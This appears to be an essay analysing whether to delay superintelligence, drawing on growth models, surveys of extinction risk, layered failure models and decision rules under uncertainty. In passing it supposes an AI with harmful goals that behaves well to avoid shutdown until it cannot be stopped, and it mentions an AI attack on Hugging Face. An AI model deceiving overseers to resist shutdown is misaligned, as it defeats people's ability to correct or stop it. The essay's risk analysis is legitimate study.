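In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) makes the best-known argument for putting safety before speed. He estimates that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, even if everyone there had a biological body. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose only about 1% of a billion-year future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one in a billion.

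The 2026 paper is consistent with *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance safety against speed, because those people may die before the benefits arrive. *Astronomical Waste* also doesn't support a permanent halt, since it counts permanently losing humanity's potential as a catastrophe comparable to extinction.

The level of risk that justifies waiting depends heavily on whether the planner wants to preserve individual people or humanity as a whole. In Bostrom's model, individuals die at a rate of 2.5% a year. Carlsmith put the yearly risk to humanity from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Suppose that superintelligence would remove that risk and that research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year. For a planner concerned with humanity's survival, waiting is then better at any AI risk above 0.9%, compared with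 19% for a planner concerned only with existing people. If the AI risk started at 10%, the first planner should wait about 22 years, while the second should launch immediately.

Someone who thinks we have no duty to bring more people into existence can reject the argument from future lives. But they might still value humanity's survival for other reasons, such as wanting what people have built to last.

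### Can faster growth lower the total risk?

Delaying superintelligence is less attractive if the world is already dangerous without it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that much of the research on the trade-off between development and safety assumes that an economy that stops developing is perfectly safe.

Faster technological growth can make extinction less likely in two ways. It can bring forward technologies that protect people from existing dangers, and it makes societies richer and so more willing to spend on safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve.

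The argument depends on separating the risk of remaining at a dangerous level of technology ("state risk") from the risk of developing something new ("transition risk"). Suppose that existing weapons carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and that people need 100 years to develop a defence against them. To develop it, they must carry out ten experiments, each with a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 13.9%. If they work twice as fast, they face the weapons for only 50 years and carry out the same ten experiments, so the total falls to 9.5%. But if hurrying doubles the risk of each experiment, the total is 14.0%, about the same as at the slower pace.

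The paper itself states this condition, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). If the yearly danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk. There is then a best speed, which is above zero as long as there is any state risk. An earlier version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), says that speeding up can also make things worse if government policy is extremely bad.

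A comment on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggests that if the world is fairly safe now and the coming peak of danger is very high, it might be better to stay where we are than to go through the peak, however quickly.

The hopeful version of the argument fits superintelligence poorly. Most of the risk comes from the transition, and rushing probably increases that risk because safety research needs time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is also about technology as a whole, so it could support faster work on vaccines, computer security and AI safety without supporting a faster launch of superintelligence. It is a better argument against stopping technological development forever than against delaying one especially dangerous system.

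### Limits for other hazards

Regulators of other technologies tolerate only much smaller risks. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in its guidance on nuclear power stations, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for any member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

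A 1% chance of extinction would give everyone a 1% chance of death, which is a hundred times the British limit if the danger came in a single year and five times the limit if it were spread over 20 years. The comparison isn't entirely fair to superintelligence, because countries can get electricity from other sources if a reactor is too dangerous, but there may be no other way to get the longer lives Bostrom has in mind. Consent also matters, since people often accept risks from surgery that they would not let a power company impose on them. But a limit on each person's risk doesn't account for everyone dying at once, which is a reason to set a stricter limit for extinction.

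The nearest historical case is Arthur Compton's limit on the acceptable chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use this limit as a standard for AI. It comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, 14 years after the first atomic test. In Buck's paraphrase, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance had been higher than about three in a million, but it was slightly lower.

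It is doubtful that anyone calculated such a chance. In the Los Alamos report on the question, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how quickly a reaction in the air would gain and lose energy, and concluded that it would die out. They gave a margin of safety, not a probability. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, later insisted that ignition was impossible rather than improbable. The interview is therefore some evidence of what Compton considered tolerable, but poor evidence that the Manhattan Project followed a numerical limit.

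A limit of three in a million would also be almost impossible to apply to superintelligence, because the chance of a mistake in calculating the risk would probably be larger than the limit. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this argument about other extreme risks. In practice, a government that adopted Compton's figure would be deciding not to build superintelligence until its scientists understood it about as well as Bethe understood the atmosphere.

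### What counts as a non-negligible risk

The level of risk that would change the best policy depends on which policies are available and what people value. The limits in this table apply to a planner without rivals.

| Basis | Choice | Refuse or wait if the risk is above | What the planner values or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2026 | Now or never | 97% | Only the life expectancy of living people, which could reach 1,400 years |
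| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1 | Now or never | 45% | Wealth, which never stops adding to welfare |
| Bostrom, 2026 | Now or never | 33% | Living people, who would gain only 20 years each |
| Jones, γ = 2 | Now or never | 29% | Wealth and lives twice as long |
| Bostrom, 2026 | Now or later | 19% | Living people, with research cutting the risk by a tenth each year |
| Jones, γ = 2 | Now or never | 4.9% | Wealth, which soon adds little to welfare |
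| The same waiting rule, for humanity | Now or later | 0.9% | Humanity's survival, with other dangers at 0.1% a year |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 | Now or never | 0.28% | Wealth, when life is already close to as good as it can get |
| Compton, according to Buck | Proceed or stop | 0.0003% | Avoiding extinction, even at a high military cost |

*Astronomical Waste* doesn't fit in the table because it gives no threshold for the total risk. On its view, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk, and a reduction of one part in a billion is enough to justify waiting a year.

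The table shows which assumptions would support an immediate launch for someone who puts the risk at 10%. Extra wealth would be enough only if γ is close to 1. Very long lives would be enough, but only for someone who gives little weight to humanity's survival and doubts that another year of research would reduce the risk by much more than a tenth. If research cut the risk by a fifth each year, even a planner who cared only about living people should wait a little.

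## How likely is extinction, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Whether someone who puts the extinction risk at 10% should delay superintelligence or launch it depends on their view of what matters. But nobody knows whether 10% is close to right. Published estimates range from almost zero to well over half, and they often measure different things. Some count only the death of everyone, while others include permanent loss of control, and the periods they cover range from three years to a few thousand.

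### What AI researchers thought in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the largest survey of AI researchers, which they ran in autumn 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They heard from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. Some of these people received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

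| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

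The second row is a reason to be wary of using these figures. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy humanity, so the second answer should be lower than the first, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the 2022 survey had the same gap. People probably judge a disaster to be more likely when the question describes how it would happen.

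Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of how the survey framed its questions and said that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had declined to take part. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies that it keeps the wording almost identical from year to year so that it can at least measure changes. It also says it compared the people who answered with those who didn't.

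The figures also reflect opinion in 2023. The same researchers expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Researchers who misjudged the speed of progress that badly may have misjudged the danger too. If they assumed there would be decades to do safety research, their estimates were probably too low.

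Although respondents believed in the risk, only 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would.

### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at physical and cognitive tasks.

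Unlike most estimates, these give separate risks for different rates of AI progress. But they don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. Progress might be slow because AI is hard to build or because governments hold it back, and the risk could be higher in the second case.

Killing everyone is also harder than killing a tenth of humanity. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts estimated a 12% chance of a catastrophe that size by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. Superforecasters estimated 2.1% and 0.38%. If similar ratios still apply, the 2026 panel's 10% corresponds to an extinction risk of roughly 2%.

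The panel may be underestimating how fast AI is progressing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes people. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. This is a reason to give the panel's figure for rapid progress more weight than its figure for slow progress.

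Individual estimates go higher. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news brief, he considers today's models low-risk. He worries about a superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself, and he said that Anthropic had not found a way to align one. Amadori and colleagues list a 50% estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI. Klainerman cites estimates of about 50% from Irving and 70% within three years from Williams. Williams's estimate applies only under certain conditions, so comparing it with Hubinger's requires knowing how likely those conditions are.

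Klainerman, one of the strongest sceptics, gives no probability, but he calls predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He argues that present systems improve at goals people set for them, and that nobody has shown that AI can keep improving itself without human direction. He compares this to making life in a laboratory, where chemists can produce many parts of a cell but, after 70 years, still can't assemble parts that keep one another going.

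His argument is about whether superintelligence will arrive, not whether people could control it. It is weaker against dangers that don't require AI to come up with new scientific ideas. Millions of systems with roughly human abilities might pose such a danger if they ran much of the economy and many weapons.

#### How much depends on who answers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question as Grace and colleagues to an audience at Harvard. The median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' 5%. The slightly different wording and the more than two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but people who go to a talk about extinction are also likely to be worried about it already.

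Researchers who work on AI safety may likewise have chosen the field because they were worried, so their estimates may not be neutral. Asking other AI researchers doesn't solve the problem, because *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many of them have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

Asking AI doesn't help either. Kauk (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while nine-tenths of human researchers answered between 0% and 70%. The models were probably repeating what people had written, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. An official who asks a chatbot may therefore get the false impression that researchers agree.

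### Building an estimate from parts

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, break the question into four layers of protection. Any one of them would be enough to save humanity:

1. **Technical plateau.** Science proves too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
2. **Cultural plateau.** People ban the research that would make it powerful enough.
3. **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
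4. **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any AI that has destructive goals.

The estimated risk is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on through all four. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing, the risk is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. It rises to 6.25% if each chance is 50%, and to about 66% if each is 90%.

Much of the disagreement about AI policy is over which layer will hold. Klainerman relies on the first, supporters of Plan S on the second and Amodei mainly on the third. Narayanan and Kapoor, who propose audits and automatic shut-offs, rely largely on the fourth.

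Cappelen and colleagues think it is hard to avoid a risk of at least 5% that AI will destroy humanity. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, keeping the total risk below 5% requires more than 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work, because 20% × 25% = 5%. But their definition of destruction includes a drastic fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and their estimate covers a few thousand years. The chance that everyone dies this century could be much lower.

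The estimate also depends on the number of layers. Someone who has no idea whether a layer will hold may give it a 50% chance of failing. The chance that every layer fails is then 12.5% with three layers, 6.25% with four, and 1.6% with six.

#### When the layers fail together

Multiplying the layers' chances of failure gives a badly wrong estimate if people judge each layer separately and forget that one cause can make several fail. A fierce race between states would make a ban less likely and leave less time for work on alignment and oversight. It would also bring in money that might overcome a technical plateau.

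Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a race, and that each layer then fails 70% of the time. Without the race, each fails about 3.3% of the time. Each layer's overall failure rate is still 10%, but the chance that all four fail is:

0.1 × 0.7⁴ + 0.9 × 0.033⁴ ≈ 2.4%

This is 240 times the 0.01% we would get if the failures were independent. The table's middle column uses this example for the 10% row. For the 50% row, it assumes an even chance of a race, with each layer failing 80% of the time in a race and 20% of the time otherwise.

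| Each layer's failure rate | Independent failures | Failures partly linked | All fail or none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% | 20.6% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 2.4% | 10% |

Someone who gives each of the four layers a 90% chance of working could put the risk at 0.01% if the layers fail independently, or at 10% if they all fail together. Dependence between layers can also lower the risk. If an early failure of alignment frightened governments into a ban, the risk would be lower than multiplying the separate failure rates suggests.

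The risk is 24% with the race and about one in a million without it, so the average of 2.4% describes neither case. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, makes a similar point about an estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. When the probability of each step is uncertain by several factors of ten, a few very dangerous possibilities can produce most of the average. In the example, a government would learn more by finding out whether a race was coming than by refining the 2.4%.

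### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case against these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as an insurer does with drivers' accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction and no other event is similar enough. The second is to calculate the risk from a reliable model, as a physicist can for a large asteroid using records of smaller impacts, but nobody has such a model of technology and politics. Estimates of extinction from AI therefore rest on the third, personal judgement.

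Estimates differ widely, even among people who have studied the question. Participants in the 2022 tournament spent months trying to persuade one another, with a financial incentive, but few changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts gave final estimates above 12%, and another quarter gave estimates below 0.25%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave estimates of 1% or less.

A good track record can't show who is right about very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the other was better. By their formula, larger errors would show up much sooner, after tens of thousands of forecasts if the minimum were 10% and a few dozen if it were 50%. Track records are therefore useless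 for choosing between 1% and one in a million, but they could reveal that a forecaster habitually exaggerates risks. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to superintelligence, though.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, for two reasons. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it. The scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has reason to guess high. The second reason is weak for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

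Their best argument is about legitimacy. A democratic government that restricts what people may build owes them reasons they can examine, and "experts say 10%" is not such a reason. But this is a stronger objection to quoting the number than to acting on the risk. A government could publish its reasons for thinking superintelligence might escape control and let people challenge them.

#### Why ignoring the number also assumes one

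A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can say how likely extinction is, nobody can say that restrictions are unnecessary or, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that they are likely to increase the risk. The break-even formula illustrates this. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and a halt is certain to work, a government that weighs expected losses and still allows the race is acting as though the chance of a deadly route is below 4.8%, even if it never states that estimate.

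Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it makes false alarms rarer and missed dangers more common. That tradeoff is good for encryption software but much riskier for superintelligence. The reader's reply is right, but it doesn't make 10% any better supported than 1%.

Another reader pointed out that an estimate is hard to use unless it specifies what people will do about the danger. With an asteroid, the clear baseline is the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. With AI, people create both the danger and the protection. If a forecaster says 3% because they expect strict regulation, and an official drops the regulation after reading that figure, the estimate no longer applies. Hubinger's figure has this problem too, since *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI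 Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) describes it as the risk without proper safeguards.

### Would a warning come first?

If smaller accidents reliably came before a fatal one, governments could wait for them before acting and wouldn't need a good estimate of the risk. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect early disasters that would lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

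The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If one happens, the experts gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Together, these figures imply about a 31% chance of such an event by 2035 and a 16% chance by 2031. If superintelligence arrives in the early 2030s, it will probably arrive before any such event.

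Governments may respond to events less serious than a disaster. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government acted quickly, but it only limited who could use those models and didn't stop anyone from building more capable ones. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, called a recent attack by an AI model on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a warning that labs should coordinate. According to TMTPost, he still thought the race might be hard to avoid.

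The warnings the panel most often expects, errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, would justify better protection for power grids but provide little evidence about whether people can control a superintelligence. The most dangerous system might give the least warning, because an AI with harmful goals that could foresee being shut down would do best to behave well until nobody could stop it.

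Good safety work can also prevent the accidents that would warn people of danger. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety measure that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. They want safety researchers to plan how to turn an accident or near miss into support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. An obvious first step would be to require developers to report near misses, so that people could learn of the danger without a disaster.

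Waiting for warnings therefore makes most sense if AI progresses slowly, because there would be more time for something to go wrong on a small scale and for governments to respond. If AI progresses rapidly, the experts think the danger is about five times as great, and there would be much less time for a warning to be useful.

### Where the dispute changes the decision

The models of delay give limits near 1%, 10% and 50%, among others, and the estimates fall on both sides of some of them:

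| Range | Estimates |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | Superforecasters in 2022 (0.38%) |
| 1% to just under 10% | AI experts in 2022 (3%), the 2023 researchers' median (5%), the 2026 panel with slow progress (2%) |
| 10% to just under 50% | The 2023 researchers' mean (16.2%), the 2026 panel with rapid progress (10%), Hubinger (above 10%) |
| About 50% or more | Hinton, Irving, the Harvard audience |

The dispute hardly matters to someone who would accept a risk of up to 50%, since only the most worried people would tell them to stop. Someone with a limit of 1% also gets a fairly clear answer, which is to stop, because most of these estimates are higher. The exceptions are the superforecasters' estimate and perhaps the 2026 panel's figure for slow progress, which would fall below 1% if it counted only extinction. But anyone with a 1% limit has to take Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about small risks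 seriously, because no track record could show whether the superforecasters were too optimistic or everyone else was too gloomy.

The dispute matters most when the limit is 10%. Even the choice of average can then reverse the policy, since the researchers' median of 5% is below the limit and their mean of 16.2% is above it. If a government thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, it should use the mean. For example, a 50% chance that the risk is 30% and a 50% chance that it is zero give an overall risk of 15%. But a few people who answer 90% without much thought can push the mean over the limit.

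People can also agree on a decision while disagreeing about both the estimate and the limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a 2026 survey of 111 US national security professionals, supported by the Future of Life Institute. In it, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050. The survey also asked how much risk they would accept, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes as the threshold for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. Ten million deaths is about 0.1% of humanity, so the answers are better evidence about how respondents view the race for AI leadership than about extinction.

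## How should a government choose while the risk is unknown?

A government that can't tell whether the extinction risk is 1% or 20% still has to choose a policy, because carrying on as before is also a choice. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the two mistakes governments could make about a treaty to stop work that brings superintelligence materially closer. If they wrongly refuse to sign, humanity dies out. If they wrongly sign, they lose the benefits of advanced AI and may fall behind countries that ignore the treaty.

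Economists call uncertainty "Knightian" when people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* argues that such uncertainty is real and may affect AI. Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing under it, some of which don't require probabilities.

### Four rules for the same choice

In the earlier loss table, missing a danger costs 200, a needless halt costs 10, and the right policy costs nothing.

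Under the **expected value** rule, the government multiplies each loss by its probability and picks the policy with the smaller total. If a halt is certain to work, the government should halt when the fast route is more than 4.8% likely to be deadly.

Under **maximin**, the government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The largest possible loss is 200 from racing and 10 from halting, so it halts. The government can apply this rule without knowing any probabilities, but that also means it would halt even if the chance of danger were one in a trillion.

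Maximin cannot choose between halting and racing if the halt might fail, because extinction is then the worst outcome of both. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a forum post, also finds a tie when it compares the worst cases of pausing and continuing AI. If a failed halt did any harm before everyone died, such as subjecting people to years of inspections, maximin would even favour racing. Such a small detail can reverse the rule's recommendation, which makes the rule hard to take seriously.

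Under **minimax regret**, the government picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains. An action's regret is the gap between its result and the best result that any available action would have produced. If the route is deadly and a halt would have failed, everyone dies either way, so neither racing nor halting brings any regret. The largest regret is 200 for racing, when the route is deadly and a halt would have worked, and 10 for halting, when the route is safe. The government therefore halts.

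However, minimax regret implicitly assumes a probability. In the simple table, a government using minimax regret halts whenever a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, just as a government using expected value would if it thought the route was 50% likely to be deadly. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives a similar result for a choice between a familiar policy and a new one whose value lies within a known range. Under minimax regret, a planner acts as though the new policy's value were in the middle of the range, while under maximin the planner always keeps the familiar policy. So an official who refuses to use a 10% estimate because nobody can justify it may end up acting as though the probability were 50%, which is no easier to justify.

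The **precautionary principle** has several versions. The strictest forbids anything that might endanger the public until someone proves it safe (Winter and Bullock, 2026, *Radical Optionality*). That would rule out superintelligence for the foreseeable future. But nobody can prove that a worldwide halt is safe either, so a government that applied the rule consistently would have to forbid both. The European Union's version weighs the consequences of regulating against those of not regulating, which makes it much like an expected-value calculation.

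*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) makes the principle more exact for a choice between a well-understood option and one that could bring nasty surprises. People should choose the familiar option if the weight they give to surprises, multiplied by the extra harm the surprises would do, is greater than the other option's known advantage. If racing has a known advantage of 10 units and a surprise would do 200 units of extra harm, any weight above 5% is enough to reject racing. This rule is hard to apply here because neither option is familiar. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and nobody has banned a whole field of research worldwide for decades.

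*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that, under international law, the precautionary principle could in theory require governments to regulate AI because scientists still disagree about the threat it poses. Opponents of regulation cite the same disagreement as a reason to wait.

The four rules give these answers:

| Rule | The halt is certain to work | The halt might fail | The halt might also cause a disaster |
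|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Halt above 4.8% | Halt above 16.7% | Halt above 23% |
| Maximin | Halt | Tie | Tie |
| Minimax regret | Halt | Halt | Tie |
| Strict precaution | Halt | Halt | Forbids both |

The expected values in the last two columns are based on an assumed one-in-four chance that a halt works. The last column also includes a 2% chance that the halt itself causes a disaster as bad as extinction.

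If the danger is likely enough, all four rules favour a halt that is certain to work. They differ when the probability is small or the halt is unreliable, and these are the cases governments argue about. In the last column only expected value still gives an answer, so a government can't avoid estimating probabilities by changing its rule. It can, however, try the whole range of estimates it finds believable. If every estimate in the range leads to the same policy, the government doesn't need to know which is right.

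### Do tiny probabilities then dictate everything?

If a government maximizes expected value, a large enough loss can determine its choice, however small the probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades a victim to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites Bostrom's estimate that the future might hold 10⁵² human lives. Even if that figure had only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than a billion lives. Economic models can produce similar results. In one version of Growiec and Prettner's model, the long-run risk of extinction is almost negligible, but the planner would still give up a substantial share of all consumption to remove it.

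*Exceeding Expectations* proposes a different rule, stochastic dominance. An option dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching at least one. Applied to the loss table alone, with a halt that is certain to work, this rule requires a halt only when the route is at least 50% likely to be deadly. Below that, racing offers the better chance of losing nothing, so the government may do either. Making extinction a million times worse doesn't move this threshold, so the mugger can't exploit the rule by raising the stakes. But the rule also permits a 40% risk of extinction for the sake of faster growth, which most people would want a rule to forbid. Uncertainty about everything else that affects the future can make one option dominate at lower probabilities, so the rule may be less permissive in practice than in the table.

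*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the objection more directly, saying that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 50 times the yearly risk of death that Britain's safety regulator treats as broadly acceptable.

The objection gets stronger as the case for a halt depends on a larger loss. At a 1% risk, a halt is justified if extinction is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which many people would accept. At a one-in-a-million risk, extinction has to be about a million times as bad. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), which is about dangers from physics experiments, says that before acting on such figures people need reliable limits on the probability and the stakes. They also need to look for other hypotheses that would matter as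 much. That search usually defeats the argument at very low probabilities. Someone who imagines a one-in-a-million chance that AI research kills everyone can as easily imagine a one-in-a-million chance that stopping the research does, perhaps by leaving people without a defence against a plague.

The objection is therefore weak against someone who has reasons for putting the risk above 1%, and strong against an estimate of one in a million. Between those figures, its strength depends on how good the reasons for the estimate are.

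A government should also consider how much its own policy changes the risk. Suppose the risk is 10%, but one small country's signature on a treaty would lower it by one part in a billion. Although the danger is large, that country would be accepting the treaty's burdens for a tiny chance of making a difference. This reasoning doesn't excuse America or China, whose policies could affect the risk much more.

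### What a two-year delay is worth

If a government's believable estimates run from 1% to 20% and its break-even point is 4.8%, it would want to learn more before deciding. Option value is the benefit of being able to decide later. The value of information is how much learning more improves the decision, on average.

Suppose that if the fast route is safe, a two-year delay causes a loss of 1 and a full halt causes a loss of 10. Research during the delay has a 50% chance of showing for certain whether the route is deadly. If it does, the government halts for good if the route is deadly and goes ahead if it is safe. If the research shows nothing, the government picks whichever policy is better under its original estimate of the risk. Assume for now that halts and delays always work.

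If a government thinks there is a 3% chance that the route is deadly, its expected loss from racing at once is 3% of 200, or 6. If it waits and the route is safe, it loses 1. If it waits and the route is deadly, there is a 50% chance that research fails to show this, so the government goes ahead and everyone dies. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.5 × 200, or about 4. Waiting reduces the expected loss by about 2, which is twice the loss from a needless delay.

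| Chance that the route is deadly | Race now | Halt for good | Wait two years | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 10 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1% | 2 | 9.9 | 2 | 0 |
| 3% | 6 | 9.7 | 4 | 2 |
| 5% | 10 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 20 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 50% | 100 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The first three columns of figures show expected losses, and the last compares waiting with the better of the other two policies. Waiting is most valuable near the break-even point, where a government is least sure what to do. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of an agent choosing between two rewards. In that model, delay is often best when the agent can't easily tell which reward is better and loses little by waiting.

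A government that would otherwise race can use the break-even formula with two substitutions. If d is the loss from the delay and r is the chance that research settles the question, waiting is better when the probability of danger is above d / (d + rM). With d at 1, r at 50% and M at 200, that is about 1%. For a government that would otherwise halt for good, the first two years are the same as a two-year delay, so it loses nothing by agreeing to look at the evidence afterwards, as long as the evidence is reliable.

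Delaying for research can do more harm than good if the evidence is unreliable. Suppose the government sees a 10% chance that the route is deadly and would halt without the research. If more than about 40% of the answers the research gives about deadly routes are that they are safe, the government would have done better to halt without it.

Learning about the risk is also less useful to a government that can't act on what it learns. If a government that discovers danger has only a one-in-four chance of halting development, the threshold for waiting rises from 1% to 3.8%. Building the ability to stop therefore also makes research more valuable.

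*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) recalls a theorem that, under broad conditions, free evidence can't lower a rational person's expected utility, but notes that the theorem doesn't hold in strategic settings. A race between states is one such setting, because accurate news about a rival can make both sides less careful. The paper proves that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under quite general conditions, even in strategic settings. That matters here because much of the disagreement is over how bad extinction is compared with delay, which experiments can't measure. A government could use part of the two years to ask its citizens how they weigh extinction against delay.

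A delay creates an option only if somebody uses the time. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies deciding when to adopt AI, notes that waiting by itself teaches a company nothing about how to use the technology, while a small trial costs something but builds that knowledge. The paper adds that people have a real option only if they have a credible right to act later, a limit on what they can lose and a meaningful decision still to make. Racing doesn't meet these conditions, even if a government can stop later, because the government could lose everything before it decides to stop.

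### Measures that help under either assumption

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, think governments should spend the present period preparing to regulate. They start from four assumptions:

- AI may transform society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
- Nobody knows what benefits and dangers it will bring.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
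- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

From this they conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but gather information, hire experts and give agencies flexible powers. They call the strategy radical because they would spend almost any amount of public money on it. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, the other 5% would justify the cost. They treat lost innovation as the only serious drawback.

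Their list includes most of the measures that would help whether or not superintelligence is deadly, though verification research comes from work on treaties.

| Measure | Main cost | Who would still object |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Some staff time and a risk of leaks | Companies with trade secrets, and critics of the legal basis |
| Independent evaluation | Public money, scarce experts and access to models | Developers who fear leaks, and people who expect false comfort |
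| Lab security | Vetting, secure buildings and slower collaboration | Supporters of open models, and rivals who want to see inside |
| Verification research | Research funds, and perhaps replacing chips later | Chip makers, and people who think it prepares for a halt |
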